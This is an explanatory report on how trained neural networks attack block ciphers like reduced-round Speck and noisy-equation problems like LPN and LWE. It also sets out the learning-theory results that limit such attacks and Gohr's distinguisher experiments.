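# Neural networks against cryptography: what trained attacks have achieved and where they fall short

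## Ciphers, hard problems and what counts as an attack

Cryptanalysis is the study of how to defeat cryptography by reading an encrypted message, forging a signature or finding a secret key without authorisation. Until recently people did nearly all of this work with mathematics and statistics. Another method is to use a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers that an automatic procedure tunes on examples until the outputs fit. A network can pick up regularities that nobody described in advance, while cipher designers aim for output in which nobody without the key can find any. This report is about whether a trained network can break ciphers designed that way.

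For a long time, machine learning seemed unable to help attack modern ciphers. *SoK*, a survey of one branch of the field by Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, traces the idea of combining cryptography and artificial intelligence to 1947. It also cites work from 2012 which concluded that machine learning could not tell the output of properly used modern ciphers from random data. Opinion shifted in 2019, when Aron Gohr of the German information security office BSI used a trained network to improve on the best published attack against a weakened version of a modern cipher.

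### Block ciphers

A block cipher is an algorithm that uses a secret key to turn a fixed-length block of data (the plaintext) into a scrambled block of the same length (the ciphertext). Anyone who holds the key can reverse the process. Most block ciphers repeat one fairly weak scrambling step many times. Each repetition is called a round and mixes in its own round key, which the cipher computes from the main key.

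The cipher that matters most in this literature is Speck32/64, the smallest member of a family that six researchers at the US National Security Agency (NSA) published for devices with very little computing power. It has a 32-bit block, a 64-bit key and 22 rounds. Beaulieu, Shors and colleagues (2013) define the round on two 16-bit halves of the block, x and y, with a round key k:

new x = ((x rotated right by 7 bits) + y) ⊕ k

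new y = (y rotated left by 2 bits) ⊕ new x

The plus sign means addition that discards anything beyond 16 bits, and ⊕ means XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ. The whole round is this simple, which the designers hoped would attract analysis. They said they had built in "a sufficient security margin, but not an excessive one".

Anyone can attack such a cipher by trying every key in turn. For a key of k bits, this exhaustive search takes about 2^(k−1) encryptions on average. NSA's *Algorithms to Support the Evolution of Information Assurance Needs* counts as an attack any method that recovers the key with less work, even if it requires every input and output the cipher can produce. Exhaustive search on Speck32/64 takes about 2^63 encryptions, so a method needing 2^62 would qualify, although it would have little practical use.

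### From differences to keys

In a chosen plaintext attack, the attacker can choose the plaintexts that a device encrypts and then read the ciphertexts. The known plaintext setting assumes a weaker attacker, who has matching plaintexts and ciphertexts but cannot choose them.

Differential cryptanalysis, in its usual form, is a chosen plaintext attack that works on pairs. The attacker picks two plaintexts P and P* with a particular difference, usually P ⊕ P*, and follows what happens to that difference as the cipher encrypts both. Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, applied the method to DES, the US encryption standard of 1977, which has a 64-bit block, a 56-bit key and 16 rounds. The method depends on the fact that an XOR with the key leaves the difference untouched:

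(X ⊕ K) ⊕ (X* ⊕ K) = X ⊕ X*

So the attacker, who does not know K, still knows the difference after that step. Rotating or rearranging bits only moves the difference around. The nonlinear steps, which in DES are small lookup tables from six bits to four, make the difference uncertain, but some outcomes are far more common than others. For one input difference to the first DES table (110100 in binary), 16 of the 64 possible input pairs lead to the output difference 0010, only 2 lead to 0100, and half of the 16 possible output differences never occur. An even spread would give each of the 16 output differences 4 pairs.

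The nonlinear step in Speck is addition. The numbers 1 and 0 have a difference of 1. Adding 0 to both leaves that difference unchanged, but adding 1 to both gives 2 and 1, or 10 and 01 in binary, and the carry spreads the difference to a second bit, making it 11. Whether the difference spreads depends on data the attacker cannot see, but the attacker can work out how often it does. By linking the likely outcomes of successive rounds, the attacker gets a prediction for the difference several rounds later. Designers add rounds because the probabilities roughly multiply, which makes the prediction less likely to hold. If each of four rounds goes as predicted a quarter of the time, the final prediction holds for about one pair in 256.

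A distinguisher is a procedure that tells a cipher's output from random data better than guessing. In the version that Gerault and colleagues survey, the procedure receives two ciphertexts and must decide whether their plaintexts had one fixed difference or a random one. A neural distinguisher uses a trained network to make this decision. Its accuracy on a single pair can be only slightly better than guessing, because a small advantage becomes detectable over many pairs. A procedure that is right 55 percent of the time will label about 550 of 1,000 independent pairs correctly, while guessing would average 500, and chance typically shifts that count by only about 16.

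Detecting a pattern does not by itself let an attacker read messages. Gerault and colleagues describe how a distinguisher can be used for key recovery, an attack that finds the secret key. The attacker collects ciphertext pairs encrypted with one more round than the distinguisher covers, guesses the last round key, and uses the guess to undo that round. The resulting pairs show the expected pattern if the guess is right and look random if it is wrong. A round key in Speck32/64 has 16 bits, so the attacker has 65,536 guesses to score, and a better distinguisher needs fewer pairs to separate the right one from the rest.

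### Two problems with noise

Much of the remaining work concerns mathematical problems that are easy to state but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to solve at full size. Designers build encryption schemes so that breaking one would require solving such a problem.

Learning parity with noise (LPN) hides a string of n secret bits s. Jiang, Wen and Chen (2023), in *Practically Solving LPN in High Noise Regimes Faster Using Neural Networks*, define it through samples of the form

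y = ⟨s, a⟩ + e (mod 2)

Here a is a random string of n bits that the attacker can see, and ⟨s, a⟩ counts the positions where s and a both have a 1. Reducing this count modulo 2 leaves only its parity, which is 0 if the count is even and 1 if it is odd. The error e is 1 with probability τ, the noise rate, and otherwise 0. For example, if s = (1, 0, 1) and a = (1, 1, 1), the count is 2 and the true parity is 0. If the error is 1, the attacker receives y = 1 and cannot tell that this bit is wrong.

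Without noise the problem is easy, since elimination recovers s from n independent equations. Elimination quickly becomes unreliable as noise increases. At n = 100 and τ = 0.25, the chance that 100 equations are all correct is 0.75^100, about three in ten trillion. Jiang and colleagues note that the problem remains easy when the noise rate is below about 1/n, but that no known classical or quantum algorithm solves it in polynomial time (time that grows only as a fixed power of n) at substantially higher rates. Cryptographers have built authentication protocols and public-key encryption on this problem.

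Learning with errors (LWE) replaces bits with whole numbers modulo q, meaning that only the remainder after division by q counts. The secret s is a vector of n such numbers, and each sample is a random vector a together with

b = ⟨a, s⟩ + e (mod q)

where ⟨a, s⟩ now means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up, and e is a small random error. Take q = 13, s = (1, 0, 1), a = (5, 7, 11) and e = 1. Then 5 + 0 + 11 + 1 = 17, and b = 17 mod 13 = 4. The attacker sees a and b. In LPN most answers are exactly right and the others are plain wrong, whereas in LWE nearly every answer is slightly off.

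Both problems have a search version, where the task is to find s, and a decision version, where the task is only to tell whether the samples have this structure or are purely random. The decision version is therefore the counterpart of a distinguisher. For both problems, efficient methods can turn a solver for the decision version into one for the search version.

### What rests on LWE, and why some secrets are sparse

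Oded Regev proposed LWE for cryptography. It has become more important because quantum computers could break RSA, which depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, while nobody knows a quantum algorithm that solves LWE efficiently at suitable settings. *TAPAS* (Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues, 2025) notes that the US government has standardised LWE-based systems, including the encryption scheme CRYSTALS-Kyber, and that homomorphic encryption also depends on LWE. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it, so a hospital could have an outside service process its records without reading them. Kyber and homomorphic encryption use structured variants of LWE that save storage, but many of the network experiments use plain LWE.

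Early schemes drew the entries of s from the whole range 0 to q − 1. Designers have since moved towards narrow secrets for efficiency, with entries from −3 to 3 in Kyber and often just −1, 0 and 1 in homomorphic encryption. Some homomorphic schemes also use a sparse secret, in which most entries are zero. The number of non-zero entries is the Hamming weight, h.

*Practical FHE Parameters Against Lattice Attacks* gives two reasons for the choice. The first is that multiplying two encrypted numbers enlarges the error in the result, and with a large secret the error can swamp the data. The second is bootstrapping, the computationally intensive procedure that refreshes a ciphertext so that calculation can continue. The work it requires depends on h when the secret is sparse, and on the full length of the secret when it is not.

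Sparse secrets leave an attacker fewer candidates to search. There are 2^256 binary secrets of length 256, but only 2,763,520 of them have exactly three ones. Real schemes use weights far larger than three, though there is some unease about how large is large enough. In *CKKS KeyGen and bootstrapping*, a thread on the forum of the homomorphic encryption library OpenFHE, a developer confirmed that the library generally sets the weight h to 64 for sparse secrets, but advised against using them in practice. In another thread, *The Security of SPARSE_ENCAPSULATED vs UNIFORM_TERNARY*, a respondent based a security estimate on a weight of 192 and warned that the community's security documents do not cover sparse secrets. The group behind those documents lists a repository on sparse secrets among the current projects on its *Security Guidelines* page.

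### Lattice reduction

Most classical attacks on LWE (attacks that people design from mathematics and statistics, without a trained network) restate the equations as a geometry problem about lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points consisting of every whole-number combination of a set of basis vectors, and in realistic cases it has hundreds of dimensions. *Cool + Cruel = Dual, and New Benchmarks for Sparse LWE*, by Karenin, Kirshanova and colleagues, shows how this works. The vectors a form the rows of a matrix A, the answers form a vector b, and the errors form a vector e. The attacker can build a lattice from A and q alone, and one of its points is (b − e, s). The attacker does not know that point but knows a target very close to it, (b, 0). The gap between them, (e, −s), is small because the errors and the secret are small.

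In the toy example, the hidden lattice point is (3, 1, 0, 1), the target is (4, 0, 0, 0), and the gap is (1, −1, 0, −1). With a single equation, other lattice points are just as near the target, so a real attacker needs many equations to make the right point the nearest. The attacker then only has to find the nearest point.

The lattice problem behind LWE is hard because the same grid has infinitely many bases, and the attacker starts with one whose vectors are long and point in nearly the same directions. Lattice reduction algorithms replace this basis with one made of shorter vectors. LLL is fast but shortens the vectors less than BKZ, which works through the basis in blocks. Larger blocks give shorter vectors but require steeply more computation. Some attacks that use neural networks first run lattice reduction and then train on its output, so neural and lattice attacks on LWE overlap.

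### How to compare attacks

The obvious measure of an attack is time, counted in encryptions for a block cipher and in hours on stated hardware for LPN and LWE, but time alone is misleading because attacks also need data and memory. Biham and Shamir's attack on full DES needs only about 2^37 steps of analysis and negligible memory, but the victim's device must first encrypt 2^47 plaintexts of the attacker's choosing, which is more than a petabyte of text. They also describe an earlier attack by Donald Davies that would need about 10^26 samples to exploit every weakness it targets, although only 2^64 different blocks exist, or about 2 × 10^19. An attacker can also use more memory to save time. Martin Hellman showed that roughly 2^38 words of storage cut the search for a DES key to about 2^38 steps, after a one-off preparation that takes as long as an exhaustive search.

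The success rate matters because many attacks work only on some attempts. Karenin and colleagues report that one LWE attack succeeded in five of six cases, each within six hours on a server with a 96-core processor and one graphics card. If any one of those figures were missing, the result could not be compared with another attack's.

Attacks also differ in how far they are from threatening anything in use. For a block cipher, this distance is the number of rounds left unbroken, though even a full break of Speck32/64 would have little practical effect. NSA left this version out of its proposal for a lightweight-cipher standard of the International Organization for Standardization because the standard requires keys of at least 80 bits, and it considers only the version with a 128-bit block and a 256-bit key fit for national security systems. For LWE, the distance depends on n, q, the sizes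 of the errors and the Hamming weight of the secret. Karenin and colleagues judge that recovering the benchmark secrets used in recent comparisons of neural and classical attacks, which have weights from 11 to 25, does not threaten existing constructions. They add that this range is close to that of efficient homomorphic schemes, and that one published proposal uses weights of 22 and 24 with large dimensions.

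Researchers attack weakened versions of a cipher so that they can compare methods that would all fail against the full one. On a 22-round cipher, for example, a method that reaches 11 rounds ranks above one that reaches 7. Attacks on weakened versions can also warn that the full cipher may be vulnerable. Biham and Shamir (1991), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, could beat exhaustive search on DES with up to 15 of its 16 rounds, and their 1993 book contains the attack on all 16.

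Such progress is not guaranteed, however. The same book recounts a 1985 attack by David Chaum and Jan-Hendrik Evertse that cut the search for a DES key by a factor of 2^19 at four rounds, 2^9 at five and 4 at six, but gave no reduction at seven. They proved that attacks of this kind could not work at eight rounds or more. The number of rounds alone therefore does not show whether a result on a weakened cipher will lead to a break of the full cipher or is as far as the method can go.

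### How a network learns

A neural network takes in numbers, here the bits of two ciphertexts or the entries of a vector a, and passes them through layers of multiplication, addition and a simple nonlinear function. The multipliers are called weights, and they start out random. To train the network, a researcher supplies examples with known answers and chooses a loss, a formula that measures how wrong the outputs are. For yes-or-no questions the usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the correct answer. A network that has learned nothing assigns one half to every answer, so its loss is ln 2, about 0.693. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight w, the computer calculates the slope ∂L/∂w, the rate at which the loss L changes as w increases, and replaces w with w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. It updates all the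 weights at once, on one batch of examples after another, often many thousands of times.

Training needs many examples, because a network with enough weights can memorise a small set, noise included. Researchers therefore judge the network on a test set of examples not used in training, and a loss reliably below 0.693 there means it has found a real pattern. For block ciphers, researchers can generate as many labelled pairs as computing time allows, by encrypting under keys they choose. Samples for LPN and LWE are harder to get, since they must all come from the one secret under attack and a real eavesdropper may catch only a few. Otherwise the training setup is the same, with the vector a as the input and the noisy answer as the label. A network that predicts the answers better than chance must carry some information about s. SALSA, a series of neural-network attacks on LWE, relies on this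 principle.

### Networks as attacks and networks as attackers

Everything so far describes trained attack networks, each trained on data from a single cipher or problem to perform part of an attack. A network trained on Speck has learned nothing about LWE. What a network has learned is stored in its weights, and people can recover it only by analysing the network's internals. Usually the network does one job, such as scoring guesses at a round key, and the rest of the attack is classical.

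Since then, language-model agents have brought a very different approach. Such an agent is a general AI model, trained mostly on text and code, that reads the description of a scheme, proposes a weakness, and writes and runs programs to test it. Benchmarks such as CryptanalysisBench test these agents. The agent does not need to find patterns in ciphertext, and the program it writes may well be a classical attack that a human expert could read, check and improve. The two approaches also fail for different reasons. Gradient descent can fail when the data look so random that the gradient gives no useful direction, while an agent may overlook an algebraic flaw or misjudge how much computation an attack needs. Success with one approach is therefore poor evidence about the other, though headlines about AI breaking codes seldom distinguish them.

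## What theory says about learning a cipher or a noisy equation

A cipher with a fixed key is a function, and an attacker who has matching plaintexts and ciphertexts can use them as training examples to learn that unknown function. Predicting its output on new plaintexts would break the cipher. A secure cipher is therefore, by definition, a function that no efficient learner can predict.

### Codebreaking as a learning problem

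Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, pointed out this link while proposing a mathematical definition of learning. In the form later researchers use, a class of functions is learnable if some algorithm can take random examples of any function in the class and, with high probability, produce a rule that is wrong on only a small fraction of new examples. The algorithm must run in polynomial time and work for any distribution of examples. Researchers call this PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning.

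Valiant imagined a cipher so strong that nobody could efficiently approximate it from its outputs on chosen plaintexts, which means that the cipher is not learnable. Anyone with the key can compute the cipher quickly, so if such ciphers exist, some functions are easy to compute but impossible to learn efficiently. He called this "circumstantial evidence" because the existence of such ciphers was, and still is, a conjecture.

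In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1989), Kearns and Valiant asked how simple such a function could be. They treated the eavesdropper, Eve, as a learner. In public-key encryption, Alice publishes a program f that anyone can use to encrypt messages to her. Eve can pick any message x and compute f(x), which gives her as many correct examples of decryption as she likes. If she could learn the decryption function from them, she could read Alice's messages. The learning problem is fair because Alice has a short program for decryption, whereas no such program exists for a one-time pad, which XORs each message with a long table of random bits.

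Kearns and Valiant proved that an efficient learner for Boolean formulae, finite automata or constant-depth threshold circuits would break RSA, even if it predicted only slightly better than guessing. They described the threshold circuits as a simplified form of neural network. Their proof holds for any form of predictor the learner produces, so a larger or differently built network does not get around it, as long as the network runs in polynomial time.

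Two years later Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, compared the terms of cryptanalysis and machine learning in an invited ASIACRYPT paper, *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (1991). He matched the secret key with the function to be learned, and the set of all keys with the class it belongs to. A chosen plaintext attack resembles learning with queries, where the learner may ask for the function's value at any point. Rivest also listed mismatches. An attacker usually wants the exact key, while a PAC learner can settle for an approximation, and ciphers normally have no good approximations. He suggested using learning algorithms against simple ciphers, but found little published work that had tried it.

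The results so far apply cryptography to learning theory. *Cryptographic Primitives Based on Hard Learning Problems* (Blum, Furst and colleagues, 1993) does the reverse, building cryptography out of functions that are hard to learn. One obstacle is that "hard to learn" in Valiant's sense is too weak a guarantee, because a learner can fail by that definition and still succeed whenever n is even, which would leave a cipher safe only for odd key lengths. The paper therefore requires the functions to be hard to learn on average, for a randomly drawn function and random inputs. Under that assumption, a generator can draw a secret function f and inputs x₁ to xₘ, and output the inputs followed by f(x₁) to f(xₘ). Anyone who could tell this output from random bits could also predict f better than chance. One of the paper's generators assumes that parity functions are hard to learn from noisy examples,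 which is the LPN assumption.

These theoretical results apply equally to all efficient methods, including neural networks. They do not establish whether a particular cipher is secure. If a network recognised the output of seven-round Speck, that would show that seven rounds are too few, but it would not contradict any of these theorems. Whether networks are weaker than other attackers depends on how they learn.

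### Learning only from averages

Gradient descent adjusts a network using slopes averaged over many examples. In *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (1998), Kearns studied learners with a similar restriction because he wanted methods that still work when the data contain errors. A learner in his model submits a yes-or-no question about a labelled example, such as "are the first bit and the label both 1?", together with a tolerance α. It receives the probability that the answer is yes, correct to within α, but never sees the examples. The tolerance must not be too small, because a real learner would need about 1/α² examples to estimate the probability that accurately.

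Kearns proved that anything efficiently learnable from statistical queries is also learnable from noisy examples. Nearly every class then known to be learnable could be learned from statistical queries, with the notable exception of parity functions. Gaussian elimination finds a hidden parity on n bits from about n noiseless examples, but Kearns proved that no efficient algorithm can find it from statistical queries.

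The reason is that a nearly correct guess looks no better than a wild one. Write the label as +1 when the parity is even and −1 when it is odd, so that a secret s gives the input a the label (−1)^⟨s,a⟩. For two secrets s and s′, the product of the labels is

(−1)^⟨s,a⟩ · (−1)^⟨s′,a⟩ = (−1)^⟨s+s′,a⟩

If the secrets differ in any bit, the right-hand side is +1 for half of all inputs and −1 for the other half. An attacker with 127 of 128 secret bits right therefore predicts the true label half the time, the same as an attacker with 64 right.

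Choosing queries more cleverly does not help much. The answer to any query depends on the secret only through the correlation between the secret's parity function and some fixed function of the input. Because the parities are uncorrelated with one another, the squares of these correlations sum to at most 1/4 over all 2^n secrets. So at most 1/(4α²) secrets can shift the answer by more than α. With α = 0.01, that is 2,500 secrets, and all the others are compatible with the same reply. For n = 20, about 420 queries could in principle cover the roughly one million secrets, but for n = 128 the attacker would need about 10^35 queries.

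### How little of the secret reaches the gradient

A short calculation shows that averaged gradients have the same weakness. Let p(a) be the network's output and take the squared loss ½(p(a) − y)². For one weight w, the slope averaged over all inputs is

E[p(a) · ∂p/∂w] − E[y · ∂p/∂w]

where E stands for the average. The first term does not involve the secret at all. Everything about the secret is in the second term, which is again a correlation between its parity function and a fixed function of the input.

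Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turned this into a bound. They considered a collection of |H| possible target functions, all uncorrelated with one another, and measured how far the gradient at a given setting of the weights varies from one target to the next. They proved that

variance of the gradient ≤ G² / |H|

Here G² bounds the average squared length of the vector of slopes ∂p/∂w, so G sets the overall scale of the gradient. For parities, |H| is 2^n, so the variance is at most G²/2^n and the choice of secret typically shifts the gradient by at most about G/2^(n/2). The bound holds for every architecture, and a deeper or wider network can avoid this limit only if its G is exponentially larger.

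For n = 20, the part of the gradient that depends on the secret is about 2^−10 of the overall scale, or one part in a thousand. Single-precision arithmetic distinguishes numbers near 1 in steps of 2^−23, so this signal is some 8,000 steps high and single precision can record it easily. For n = 128, the signal is 2^−64, and even double precision, with steps of 2^−52 near 1, is about 4,000 times too coarse. A computer can store 2^−64 on its own, but adding it to the much larger part of the gradient that does not depend on the secret does not change the stored value. By this reckoning, rounding would hide the signal from about n = 46 in single precision and n = 104 in double.

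In practice, training fails at shorter lengths. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 10n units on random noiseless parities of increasing length n. The network was large enough to represent any of these parities, but around n = 30 it did no better than guessing within a reasonable time. Sampling error is a more likely cause than rounding, which is unlikely to matter at that size. An average over B examples typically differs from the true average by about 1/√B of the overall scale, so a signal of 2^(−n/2) is detectable only when B is around 2^n. That means about a million examples for n = 20, a billion for n = 30, and 3 × 10^38 for n = 128.

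Label noise harms networks less than it harms Gaussian elimination. If each label is wrong with probability τ, the correlation a network learns from is multiplied by 1 − 2τ. At τ = 0.25 the correlation halves and the network needs about four times as many examples, whereas elimination becomes useless. Noise therefore removes much, but not all, of the advantage that other methods have over networks. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (2000) gives an algorithm for noisy parities that works on individual samples and takes slightly less than exponential time. The algorithm is efficient for parities that depend only on the first k bits of an n-bit input, where k is on the order of log n · log log n, and no statistical query method can learn these parities efficiently.

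|H| also explains why sparse secrets are easier to attack. The length of a secret affects a gradient learner only through |H|, the number of candidates. There are 2,763,520 binary secrets of length 256 with three ones, so the bound allows a signal of up to about one part in 1,660, roughly what it would allow for a dense secret of only 21 bits.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also quote a companion theorem for periodic functions of a weighted sum. The LWE expression ⟨a, s⟩ mod q is one such function, because it returns to zero each time the sum reaches a multiple of q. The theorem assumes smoothly distributed inputs, so it does not cover LWE as it stands, but it is consistent with the difficulty networks have with modular sums in experiments.

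In another of their experiments, a network learned much faster when it was also given intermediate answers. Each example consisted of k small images of a sloping line, and the label was the parity of the number of lines sloping one way. One network received only this label, while another also received the slope of each line. As k grew, the first network stopped making progress, even with 20,000 training steps compared with the second's 2,500. An attacker on LPN cannot give a network this kind of help, because the intermediate answers would be parities over part of the secret, which the attacker does not know.

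### Recovering single samples from an average

The 2017 bound concerns the gradient averaged over all possible inputs, which real training never uses. Training uses the gradient on a finite batch, sometimes a single example, and that gradient can reveal a great deal. For example, the simplest possible model, p(a) = ⟨w, a⟩ with all weights at zero, has gradient −y·a on one example. If a = (1, 0, 1), the gradient is (1, 0, 1) when y = −1 and (−1, 0, −1) when y = +1. Either way, the whole example can be read from the gradient, and n linearly independent examples are enough for Gaussian elimination. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) raises this objection, noting that the bound gives a strong intuition for why gradient training fails on parities but does not prove that training on individual examples must fail.

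Shafran, Malach and colleagues (2024), in *Is ML-Based Cryptanalysis Inherently Limited?*, presented at the CRYPTO conference, went further and showed that even an average over the whole data set can give up its samples. They compared two kinds of attacker. The sample-based attacker receives a set S of pairs (x, y) and may do anything with it. The gradient-based attacker never sees S and can only consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers one type of question. The attacker submits a model h with parameters θ and a loss ℓ, and the oracle returns

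(1/|S|) · Σ ∇ℓ(h(θ, x), y)

where the sum runs over all samples and ∇ stands for the slopes with respect to θ. Shafran and colleagues showed that this description covers the published neural attacks, taking as examples Gohr's work on Speck and the SALSA attack on LWE.

They prove that a gradient-based attacker can reproduce the output of any sample-based attacker exactly, by extracting the data. For each query, the attacker designs a model whose gradient is zero on every sample except those whose x begins with a chosen string of bits, the prefix. Before the division by |S|, each matching sample adds 2 or 3 to one entry of the reply, depending on its label. A total of 0 means that no sample matches, 2 or 3 means that exactly one does, and 4 or more means that several do. If one sample matches, the rest of the reply contains that sample. If several match, the attacker repeats the query twice,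 once with 0 added to the end of the prefix and once with 1.

Suppose the hidden inputs are 001, 010 and 110. The empty prefix matches all three. The prefix 1 matches only 110, which the attacker can now read. The prefix 0 matches the other two, and extending it to 00 and 01 separates them, so five queries recover all three inputs.

In general, the search needs at most 2|S| · n queries for inputs of n bits, so a thousand samples of 128 bits would take at most 256,000 queries. Shafran and colleagues write this bound as O(|S| log |X|), where |X| = 2^n is the number of possible inputs and O means "up to a constant factor". After recovering S, the gradient-based attacker runs the original attack on it once. The extraction takes time O(|S| log² |X|), which is at most about n times the time any program needs to read the data. Other versions of the proof cover attackers that send all the queries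 at once, follow the standard gradient descent update, or work with batches.

No network in this construction learns anything. The loss and the model serve only to extract data from the oracle, and the authors liken their procedure to a malicious training algorithm. A sample-based attack chosen in advance finds the key, so using it on LPN this way takes at least as long as running it directly. The oracle must also return its averages without noise. The theorem answers the question in the paper's title by showing that averaging alone does not make gradient-based attacks inherently weaker, but it gives no reason to expect ordinary training to discover an attack.

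### Why precision reconciles the two results

The two results are compatible because they concern different parts of the gradient. The gradient on a batch of B samples is the average over all inputs plus a deviation of about 1/√B that depends on which samples are in the batch. The bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues shows that the average contains almost nothing about the secret. The prefix search reads the samples from the deviation, which acts as noise in ordinary training.

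Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved both a positive and a negative result. The positive result is that if an efficient algorithm can learn something from samples, as one can with parities, then some network of moderate size can learn it too when trained on one example at a time. The network's starting weights must be specially constructed. They do not depend on the secret, but they make training carry out the steps of the efficient algorithm. This works even with some noise in the gradients.

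With large batches and noisy gradients, the opposite holds. Abbe and Sandon showed that the probability of predicting a label wrongly is then at least

½ − (J/σ) · (1/B + C)^(1/4)

where σ is the amount of noise, J is the total size of the gradients over a training run on random labels, and C is the average squared correlation between two randomly drawn targets. For random parities C is 2^−n. At n = 128 with an unlimited batch, the last factor is 2^−32, so the error stays close to one half unless J/σ is enormous. With a batch of 10,000 the factor is 0.1, and the bound becomes empty once J/σ reaches 5. With a batch of one it hardly rules out anything. For parities of k bits among n, full-batch training of this noisy kind is efficient only if k stays fixed as n grows, which agrees with the calculation for sparse secrets.

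*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that whether training can do more than statistical queries depends on how finely gradients are rounded relative to the batch size B. In its model, each entry of the gradient lies between −1 and 1 and is rounded to a multiple of ρ. If ρ is smaller than 1/(8B), training can imitate any learner that works from samples. The share of a batch that has some property is always a multiple of 1/B, so an error well below that spacing can be rounded away and the exact count recovered. If ρ is much larger than √(log n / B), training can do no more than statistical queries can, because the rounding error hides the deviations that carry information about individual samples. The paper's results do not settle what training can do between these two limits.

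The table applies these limits to common number formats. The match is rough, because real formats have finer steps near zero than the model does, and the last column omits a constant and a factor of log n.

| Step size ρ | Similar format | Can imitate any sample-based learner if the batch is below | Limited to statistical queries if the batch is far above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^−7 | bfloat16 (16 bits) | 16 | 16,000 |
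| 2^−10 | half precision (16 bits) | 128 | 1 million |
| 2^−23 | single precision (32 bits) | 1 million | 70 trillion |

A network trained in single precision on batches of a few thousand examples is well within the range where it could in principle imitate any attack, so coarse arithmetic cannot be the general explanation for failures such as the one at n = 30. A network that starts from random weights has no mechanism for isolating samples, and the theorems do not show that training would build one.

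### What the theorems leave possible

Theory is least complete for training that starts from random weights, as nearly all practical training does. Abbe and Sandon conjectured that such training fails, even without added noise, whenever the target function has a negligible correlation with the function that a random network computes. The conjecture would cover a typical dense parity on many bits. They have proved it only under extra conditions, such as added noise.

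Theory establishes two firm limits, both narrower than "networks cannot break ciphers". No efficient method of any kind can predict a secure cipher, and training with large batches and coarse gradients cannot efficiently find long, dense parities. Both limits describe how difficulty grows with n, so they do not rule out success at a fixed small size. A parity of 20 bits, for example, has only about a million candidates, which a learner can work through given enough time. The limits also do not rule out success on sparse secrets with few candidates, or on data that another algorithm has first made easier.

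The argument about parities depends on partly correct solutions doing no better than chance, so it does not apply to block ciphers with few rounds, where such solutions often do better. Differential cryptanalysis relies on how often a given difference occurs, which is a statistical query. A network can learn such frequencies from averaged gradients without isolating a single sample. Adding rounds increases the number of pairs the network needs, as it does for a classical differential attack.

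## Experiments on block ciphers with fewer rounds

Before 2019, neural networks had beaten only old or unusual ciphers. In *Using AI for Block Cipher Cryptanalysis*, a talk about his study of Speck32/64, Gohr (2019) lists earlier attempts in which researchers used networks to break the centuries-old Vigenère cipher, imitate an Enigma machine with most of its settings fixed, and defeat an encryption scheme that itself relied on neural networks. He also quotes Bruce Schneier's claim in the textbook *Applied Cryptography* that neural nets do not work well "in the high-entropy, seemingly random world of cryptography". The output of Speck with only a few rounds is less random than that, and Gohr's network found enough structure in it to speed up an attack.

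### Telling real pairs from random ones

Gohr fixed one plaintext difference, 0x0040/0000, so the two plaintexts differ in a single bit of the left half. The network had to distinguish real ciphertext pairs, whose plaintexts have this difference, from random pairs, whose plaintexts are unrelated.

The choice of difference came from human cryptanalysis. *Enhancing Differential-Neural Cryptanalysis* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2022) explains that it occurs in the middle of one of the best known differential paths through Speck. Gohr generated a few million training examples in seconds, using random keys. Because the keys varied, the network learned how the cipher behaves in general, so an attacker can use it against any key.

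Each example has 64 bits, which Gohr arranged in four rows of 16, one for each half of each ciphertext. He fed them into a residual network, a stack of blocks in which each block adds its result to its input, making deep stacks easier to train. The network outputs a probability that the pair is real.

Gohr used the complete difference table as a strong classical distinguisher for comparison. This table gives the probability of each possible output difference after a certain number of rounds. The attacker XORs the two ciphertexts, looks up the resulting difference, and labels the pair real if that difference is more likely for real pairs than for random ones. Calculating the tables for up to eight rounds takes about 300 days of processor time and 70 GB of memory, according to the notes in Gohr's code repository, *deep speck*.

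The network did better than the table at every length from five to eight rounds. For five to seven rounds, a few minutes of training on one graphics card were enough, although a procedure that took more computation improved the seven-round network further. Ordinary training failed at eight rounds, so Gohr adapted the trained seven-round network in stages. Bao, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *More Insight on Deep Learning-aided Cryptanalysis*, later matched his eight-round accuracy with less data and time. They kept the seven-round network's layers that scan the input for local patterns unchanged and trained only the rest.

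### What 51.4 percent accuracy is worth

At eight rounds the network was right 51.4 percent of the time, which sounds useless. To see what it is worth, take N pairs, half real and half random. Guessing labels N/2 of them correctly on average, and chance typically moves that count by √N/2, its standard deviation. A distinguisher with accuracy 0.5 + δ labels δN more pairs correctly. For this lead to equal z standard deviations,

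δN = z · √N/2, and therefore N = (z/2δ)²

With δ = 0.014 and z = 3, N is (3/0.028)², or about 11,500 pairs, which is less than 100 kilobytes of plaintext. The table applies the same formula to all of Gohr's published accuracies.

| Rounds | Accuracy of the difference table | Pairs needed (z = 3) | Accuracy of the network | Pairs needed (z = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1% | 13 | 92.9% | 12 |
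| 6 | 75.8% | 34 | 78.8% | 27 |
| 7 | 59.1% | 272 | 61.6% | 167 |
| 8 | 51.2% | 15,600 | 51.4% | 11,500 |

At eight rounds, the network's lead of 0.2 percentage points reduces the data needed by roughly a quarter. Adding the eighth round has a much larger effect, multiplying the network's data requirement by almost 70.

Key recovery is a slightly different test, because each guess at the last round key produces a batch of pairs that look either all real or all random. If the network is wrong equally often on both kinds, the gap between the scores of two such batches is twice as large, so a quarter as many pairs are enough. But there are 65,536 possible guesses. If the gap is three standard deviations, about 90 wrong guesses would reach the right guess's expected score by chance. At five standard deviations, the expected number falls to about 0.02, and the eight-round network needs around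 8,000 pairs to get there.

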